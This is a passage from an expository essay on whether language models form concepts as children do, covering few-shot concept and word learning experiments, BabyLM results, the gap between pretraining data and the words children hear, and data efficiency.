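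The match with people also depends heavily on tuning. Before tuning, Gemma accounted for only about half of the variation in people's answers, and a 2025 version of GPT-4 did about as well. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a Brown University manuscript, repeated the comparison with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models and again found that untuned models fit people's answers poorly. It suggests that tuned models may do better because they have seen human answers, not because they share people's basic logical notions. Even 2 percent of Gemma's weights is more than a hundred million adjustable numbers, far more than the Bayesian model has.

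Training a model to predict human language rewards it for imitating human thought, so its human-like behaviour may come from shared principles or only from imitation. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who did not take part in the study, raised this broader problem in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026).

Roundabout rules like GPT-4's may be typical when models learn from labelled examples. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open models 100 or 200 examples of concepts that required certain attributes to be low, medium or high. The examples ruled out every other concept of the permitted kinds. The models often predicted new labels accurately but failed to state the concept. They tended to include irrelevant attributes and to allow too many levels. Written reasoning did not reliably help,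 but training a model to state one kind of concept also improved its statements of other kinds. So the failure comes at least partly from habit, though these models, too, are older ones.

### Why the two tasks give different pictures

The wudsy task shows the learner many more examples than the number game does. By the last quarter of a wudsy list, a model has seen the labels of more than 50 objects. In the number game, o1-mini did badly with one example and much better with four. Both results are compatible with models needing somewhat more initial evidence than people do.

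The two tasks also provide different kinds of evidence. In the wudsy task, the learner also finds out which objects are not wudsy. If the word means "blue" and the learner suspects "blue or green", a single green object labeled "not wudsy" rules out that guess. In the number game, the learner is never told that 10 doesn't belong. The learner can reject "even numbers" only by noticing that the examples would be a strange coincidence if that were the concept. The models skipped this step when Padmanabhan and colleagues asked a bare question. A model could therefore be good at using negative examples to rule out hypotheses but poor at applying the size principle.

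The third difference is that Bazigaran and Sohn tested o1-mini without further training, while the 84.8 percent figure comes from a model trained on thousands of human answers to the same kind of question. Without that training, the models in both studies gave answers that differed considerably from people's. The studies therefore disagree less about ordinary language models than their conclusions suggest. Loo and colleagues showed that a network can learn to acquire rules as people do, which is compatible with Bazigaran and Sohn's finding that an ordinary model from 2024 didn't guess as people do.

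### New words from a few sentences

Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn words from hearing them in sentences, without labels. A reader who sees "Susie learned to dax last winter" and a remark about daxing down a snowy mountain can gather that daxing is something like skiing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained small models to do this. Each training exercise consisted of five sentences that used the same uncommon word, with a placeholder substituted for it. The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before. Since the same placeholder stood for thousands of different words, the model could not memorise a meaning for it and had to work one out in each exercise.

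In the main test, the model was given four unfamiliar words, each used in four sentences, and had to choose which of them belonged in a further sentence. Guessing would score 25 percent. Models trained only on speech to children were right 72 percent of the time, and models trained on a broader child-sized collection 77 percent. Llama-3 8B, which was trained on vastly more text, scored 71 and 78 percent on the same two tests. A model trained directly to learn words from a few uses evidently doesn't need an enormous amount of text to do so.

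Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on this test by matching topics, since a sentence about snow probably goes with other sentences about snow. They therefore also tested whether a model could tell from one sentence that a new word was, for example, a noun, and recognise it in an unrelated sentence. Llama-3 8B chose correctly between two words 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the same kind of practice, it scored 83 percent. This practice changed only the vectors for two special symbols, the placeholder and the mark between sentences, so most of the ability must have been there already. Some of the gain may also come from no longer using made-up words like "dax", whose spelling could mislead the untrained model.

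The practised model often inferred meanings that were roughly right but imprecise. From a sentence in which a collector inspects an antique watch and sighs that it is a "swiz", the model inferred that a swiz is something not genuine. The word means a deception or trick. A person who had seen only that sentence might well make the same mistake.

This training, like that in Lake and Baroni's work on invented languages, gives the model practice at the kind of task it is later tested on. That is less of an objection here, because children do keep meeting new words and hearing them again, whereas they don't practise on random grammars. However, they seldom hear five uses of a word in a row, and they usually have something to look at.

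### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Tenenbaum's learner chose among concepts that Tenenbaum had listed in advance. People have no such list, and they would never finish searching through every possible program. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose candidate concepts and an explicit Bayesian procedure to weigh them.

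Each hypothesis in their system is a short English description paired with a Python program. When a new example arrives, the language model revises some of the current hypotheses. The system then runs the programs to check how well each hypothesis explains all the examples so far, favors short descriptions, drops the poor hypotheses and copies the good ones. It keeps only a few hypotheses at a time, which the researchers consider closer to what people can manage.

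One test involved 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. The system used only five proposals at a time, but it predicted which rules people find hard far better than an earlier program that searched through up to 500,000. The language model alone did not solve these problems or match people.

The system also made a mistake that people make in a version of the number game. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they stick with it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in either order, but a learner that carries only a few hypotheses forward may drop the right one before the later numbers arrive. When people had to memorise other numbers at the same time, they held on to their first idea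 even more firmly, and the system behaved the same way when it kept 20 hypotheses instead of 70.

In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule, the system also chose which arrangements to try, picking those that would best distinguish between its current hypotheses. It predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian learner designed for the game. It resembled people most when given a moderate amount of computation, and with more it no longer made the mistakes that people make.

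These results are more informative about people than about whether language models have concepts, because the researchers built the Bayesian part themselves. They do show that a language model can propose the kinds of hypotheses people consider, including ones that nobody listed in advance. Padmanabhan's models had the same kind of knowledge but made little use of it when they only had to answer yes or no. The unaided models seem to lack the routine of considering several hypotheses at once and checking each against the evidence. Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately avoided reasoning models, which may have learned some of that routine in training.

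### After the conversation ends

A person who works out what "dax" means on Monday may still know it on Friday, but nearly all the learning described so far is in-context learning, which is lost once the prompt is gone. The small models of Wang and colleagues are an extreme case. Their placeholder stands for a different word in each exercise, so they become good at learning words without keeping any of them. The tuning by Loo and colleagues did change Gemma's weights, but it taught the model how people answer, and the meaning of "wudsy" still had to come from the examples in the prompt every time.

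Updating a model's weights is the obvious way to make a new concept last, but it may not produce the same kind of knowledge that people acquire. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland gave people and language models the same new inputs to learn, and the models learned them through further training. People generalised well, but the models largely failed to and were more influenced by their earlier expectations. The people who did best had actively organised the material into an efficient form as they learned it.

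Further training only rewards a model for predicting the inputs, which it can do without finding the pattern behind them. When the examples are in a prompt, the same model can compare them. This could also explain why the models Cohen and colleagues studied often failed to adjust related facts after an edit to their weights.

Developers can make a new word available in later conversations by saving notes and adding them to the prompts. A model given a note that daxing is like skiing can use the word next week, but only if the note is in its prompt. For the model to use the word without the note, its weights have to change in a way that carries over to new uses. Pretraining does this for ordinary words, but it usually has far more than three examples of each.

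## How much training data models need compared with children

Pretraining gives a model far more examples of a word than any child gets. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to research by Gilkerson and colleagues cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). Leading AI companies rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported pretraining Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words.

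| Age | Words the child has heard | Words in Qwen3's pretraining for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–21 million | 1.3–4.5 million |
| 5 | 10–35 million | 0.8–2.7 million |
| 13 | 26–91 million | 0.3–1 million |

A listener who hears 7 million words a year would need almost 4 million years to hear as much. According to a calculation by BabyLM, a yearly challenge in training models on small amounts of text, even the 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

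These ratios are rough. Qwen3's training text includes computer code and more than a hundred languages, and the figures for children leave out what they read. The ratios also reflect how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to learn an ordinary concept.

### What the gap might show

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that people often dismiss language models as irrelevant to the study of the mind because they train on far more words than children hear. A similar argument applies to concepts. If one word in 20,000 is "cat", a five-year-old who has heard 20 million words has heard "cat" 1,000 times, while Qwen3's training data contains it more than a billion times. The child had the concept CAT long before hearing the word for the thousandth time. If a model needs a billion more examples, it is probably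 storing what people tend to say about cats, case by case, rather than forming a representation that it can apply to new cases.

But a model may not need them. Chinchilla's developers found that, for a model of a given size, loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) falls with the number of training tokens D roughly as

$$L(D) = L_\infty + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

L_∞ is the loss the same model would reach with unlimited text, and B is a constant. Halving the second term takes about twelve times as much text (2^{1/0.28}). Each further improvement therefore takes much more text than the last, and a model could have a usable concept of cats very early in training. We can infer little about when it learned the concept from the total amount of text it was trained on. It is more informative to train a model on as many words as a child hears and test what it has learned.

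### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual competition since 2023, limits the training data for language models to roughly the number of words a child hears. Entrants in the Strict track train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, slightly more than the highest estimate of what a child has heard by age 13. The Strict-Small track has a limit of 10 million words, which a child hears in one and a half to five years.

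*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest rules. Entrants may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection of 100 million words, of which 28 million are speech to children and most of the rest are children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversation and Simple English Wikipedia. A model may usually go through its text up to ten times, because the organisers consider it implausible that a child would experience every sentence hundreds of times. They do not limit computation.

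In 2025 the organisers gave separate prizes for ability at language tasks and for human-likeness. Human-likeness includes whether a model assigns low probability to words that people read slowly. The table compares the winners with GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

| Model | Words | Method | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
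| Simple Diffusion | 100M | Restores text from which many words are missing | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT | 100M | Adds practice at following instructions | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100M | Predicts next and missing words | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10M | Practises most on words it finds hard to fill in | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP | 10M | Sends each token through only part of the network | 53.2 | 31.5 |
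| GPT-BERT (2024) | 10M | Predicts next and missing words | 57.3 | 9.5 |

No Strict winner matched GPT-BERT on the language tasks. Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by less than six points, so at this scale the choice of method can matter as much as a lot of extra text. Changes to the network or to what it learns to predict worked best. Arranging the text from easy to hard, which seems closer to what parents do, was the most popular approach but less effective. Speech to children doesn't seem to be especially good training material either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training on such speech did not consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German.

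Researchers continued to change the networks in 2026. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reuses layers, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) has the model learn to split words into pieces. In a separate contest for Chinese, the winning model also learned to predict pinyin, the spelling of Chinese sounds in Roman letters (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*).

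### Grammar comes sooner than knowledge of the world

BabyLM tests grammar with BLiMP, a set of paired sentences like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Some of the 2025 BabyLM models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Apparently a network can learn much of English grammar from no more words than a teenager has heard.

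Even the highest score on the Strict leaderboard was close to guessing on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge. EWoK checks, for example, whether a model predicts that a piano in front of Ali will be on Ali's right after Ali turns left. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the highest score in September 2026 was 59.54 percent, by a model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). This model beat a plain GPT-2 network, trained under the same rules, on every benchmark of the nine except Global PIQA, which tests common sense about physical things. EWoK results are noisier than BLiMP results, but noise would not explain why even the best score was so low.

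The models also learn words in a different order from children. BabyLM compares the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them. For the GPT-2 network the correlation was slightly negative, so it had a slight tendency to learn later the words that children learn earlier. Another study found that children say "a" before "the", while models learn "the" first, possibly because it is more common. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a test of conversational sense, which checks, for example, whether a model can tell if a reply gives as much information as the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but fell well short of children, who have heard fewer words.

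Models of this size are also bad at learning from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. But Wang and colleagues trained small models specifically to learn new words from examples, and these models succeeded with about as much language as a child hears. Ordinary pretraining may therefore be a slow way to acquire the skill.

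These results make the data gap weaker evidence that models and children learn grammar differently, but stronger evidence that they learn about the world differently, which matters more for concepts like CAT. People who still think that children and models learn in similar ways explain the remaining gap in three main ways.

### A starting point from evolution

One explanation is that children need less data because evolution has already shaped much of how their brains learn. On this view, comparing pretraining with childhood alone is unfair, because models start from random weights and must also learn during pretraining what children inherit.

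Evolution can't have stored the missing text in children's genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can carry two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. Plain text of 27 trillion words would need more than 100,000 times as much space. If evolution explains the gap, it must have given children better ways to learn, such as a readiness to divide what they see into objects.

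In 2025 Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tested whether a network could benefit from such a starting point. They began with a Bayesian model whose priors, its assumptions before seeing any data, favour certain kinds of simple pattern in strings of symbols, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They sampled thousands of artificial languages from this model and trained a network on a few strings from each. After each language, they adjusted the network's initial weights so that it would learn the next one faster. The resulting initial weights contained the Bayesian model's priors in a form the network could use.

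The network could then learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, nearly as well as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed far more examples. But when McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on several million words of English spoken to children, the network with priors predicted new text only slightly better. Its advantage was greater when the networks were trained on less text.

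Beinborn (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found something similar with cruder methods. Models trained first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules) had lower loss on language than models that started from random weights. But they did not consistently do better on tests of linguistic ability, and an equal amount of extra language data helped more.

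These experiments show that a network can need far less data when its priors favour patterns like those it has to learn. They don't show that evolution gave children such priors, or that priors could account for a ratio in the hundreds of thousands. The priors in these experiments also concerned patterns in strings, whereas priors that helped with learning CAT or CAUSE would presumably have to concern objects and events.

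### Seeing, acting and asking

A child who hears "cat" usually has other information about cats, and can often see one at the time. Counting only words therefore leaves out most of what children learn from. This would explain why BabyLM models are so much better at grammar, which is present in the text, than at knowing where objects are.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a 2024 study by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, who trained a network on 61 hours of video from a single child. The child, who lived in Australia, wore a head-mounted camera on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained the network to give similar vectors to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different vectors to mismatched frames and words. The recordings contained only about a quarter of a million spoken words.

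The network then had to choose which of four frames showed, for example, a ball. Across 22 concepts it was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67 percent. When Vong's team shuffled which words went with which frames during training, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the network had learned from which words and objects occurred together. It got only 35 percent right on pictures of objects against a plain background, which suggests that its concept of a ball was closely tied to the balls in one home.

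Later results are mixed. Xueyi Ke and colleagues reported in 2025 that Vong's network had units that responded to kinds of things whose names were not in its vocabulary, so it had learned more from images than the words alone could teach it. Bria Long and colleagues collected hundreds of hours of similar video from more children for the BabyView project. Models trained on it improved as they got more video, but they still did worse than models trained on pictures selected by researchers, especially on visual tasks, so a child's view is evidently not enough for a model to learn as a child does.

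BabyLM entrants could train models on captioned pictures as well as text, but no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' baseline models in 2024 or 2025. One study found that training on pictures made models worse at grammar. These results are weak evidence that sight is unimportant, because most of the pictures came from the internet and the organisers supplied them in a processed form that may have limited what models could learn. A captioned still picture also doesn't show what happens when a child pushes a ball.

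Children can also ask questions and get corrections. In the 2025 contest's interaction track, one small model wrote stories, and a larger Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. With less than a million words of this practice, the small model improved as much in some respects as a model trained on 100 million. However, no interactive entry did better overall than the best text-only ones. The Llama model had also been trained on trillions of words, so part of the reduction in data came from that earlier training, much as a child benefits from what a well-read parent has learned.

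Blind children are evidence that sight doesn't explain the whole gap. They learn to talk, and acquire colour concepts to a considerable extent, without hearing thousands of times more words than other children. But they can still touch things, move about and ask questions, and nobody has yet given a language model all of these abilities at a child's scale.

### Learning more than a child

The third explanation is that models need more words because they learn more, including specialist subjects and languages that a five-year-old doesn't know. The gap between models and children might be much smaller if it were measured in words per fact learned. The formula for loss supports this to some extent, since most of a model's training may go towards learning things that rarely come up.

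In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) removed much of this extra breadth. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages to keep only what American schools teach up to the fifth grade, when pupils are about 11, and trained models of up to 5 billion weights on the result. Bigger models, further training and examples in the prompt all improved performance on material the text covered, but none helped meaningfully with more advanced material.

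Even after this filtering, the text contained 88 billion tokens, or about 66 billion words. That is at least 850 times what an 11-year-old has heard. However, Li and colleagues wanted to control what the models knew and did not look for the smallest amount of text that would teach them the same things, so the ratio again reflects how much text the models were given more than how much they needed.

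BabyLM is a better test of whether models need more text because they learn about more subjects. EWoK tests only things that most children know, such as where the piano is after someone turns. A model trained on 100 million words has had more language than a child but still mostly fails the test. Breadth can explain why developers use trillions of words, but it can't explain why 100 million are too few to learn what most children know.

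### Lower loss and fewer words

Models have recently become much better at predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported the loss of 13 of OpenAI's models since 2022. Lower loss means better prediction. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity now falls by 14 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

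This does not mean that models now need fewer words, because developers can lower the loss with a larger network or more text as well as with better methods. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the acceleration to two years of accumulated research combined with larger training runs. This is an outsider's guess. Larger runs also usually involve more text. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a model learns an everyday concept such as "cat".

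A lower loss doesn't guarantee more of the relevant ability either, as Beinborn's music-trained models show. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but this claim is about large models in general, not particular concepts.

Less computation is not the same as less text. Training takes roughly

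$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. Suppose developers have a budget of 10²⁶ operations. A model using 500 billion weights per token could get through 33 trillion tokens on that budget. If its developers halved N, they would halve the computation and the model would read exactly as much.

More computation can take the place of more text. In the 2024 BabyLM challenge, entrants who used more computation tended to get higher scores from the same number of words, partly by training on the text many times. After the organisers limited repetition, computation and scores were not strongly related in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks.

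To measure data efficiency, researchers would have to fix a level of performance and find the least text each method needs to reach it. If a new method needs half as much text as an old one, data efficiency has doubled. It would take about 18 doublings to get from Qwen3's 27 trillion words to the 91 million heard by a 13-year-old who is regularly talked to. A model that only had to know what a 13-year-old knows would start much closer to the child's figure.

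### Is data efficiency a test of having concepts?

If a model trained on trillions of words ended up with a representation that referred to cats, combined freely with its other concepts and worked in any task, it would be odd to say that it lacked the concept CAT because it had needed so much training. A pupil who needs three years of lessons to understand fractions has the same concept as one who needed a week. Some theories do make a concept's history matter, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, base reference on it. But those theories depend on how the history connects the representation to cats, not on how many words the model needed.

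Slow learning can still be a sign that a model lacks human-like concepts. If a model has to see "cat" in each new kind of sentence before it can handle the word there, it probably doesn't have a single representation that it can recombine. But the language of thought view predicts fast learning only once a learner has the right parts, and children also learn their first words slowly. A model's pretraining total includes everything it read before it had any concepts.

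The number of examples a trained model needs to learn a new concept is better evidence about the concepts it has than the number of words in its pretraining data. A test of this should also check that the model can use the new concept in other contexts, because a model could seem to learn a made-up word like "dax" from two sentences just by matching their topics.

The total matters more to anyone who wants to use language models to explain how children learn. For them, it is a serious problem if a model needs a thousand lifetimes of speech to learn where the piano is, even if it ends up knowing this as well as a person does. Matching the total would not be enough, because a BabyLM model can be trained on no more words than a child hears and still learn them in a different order from children.
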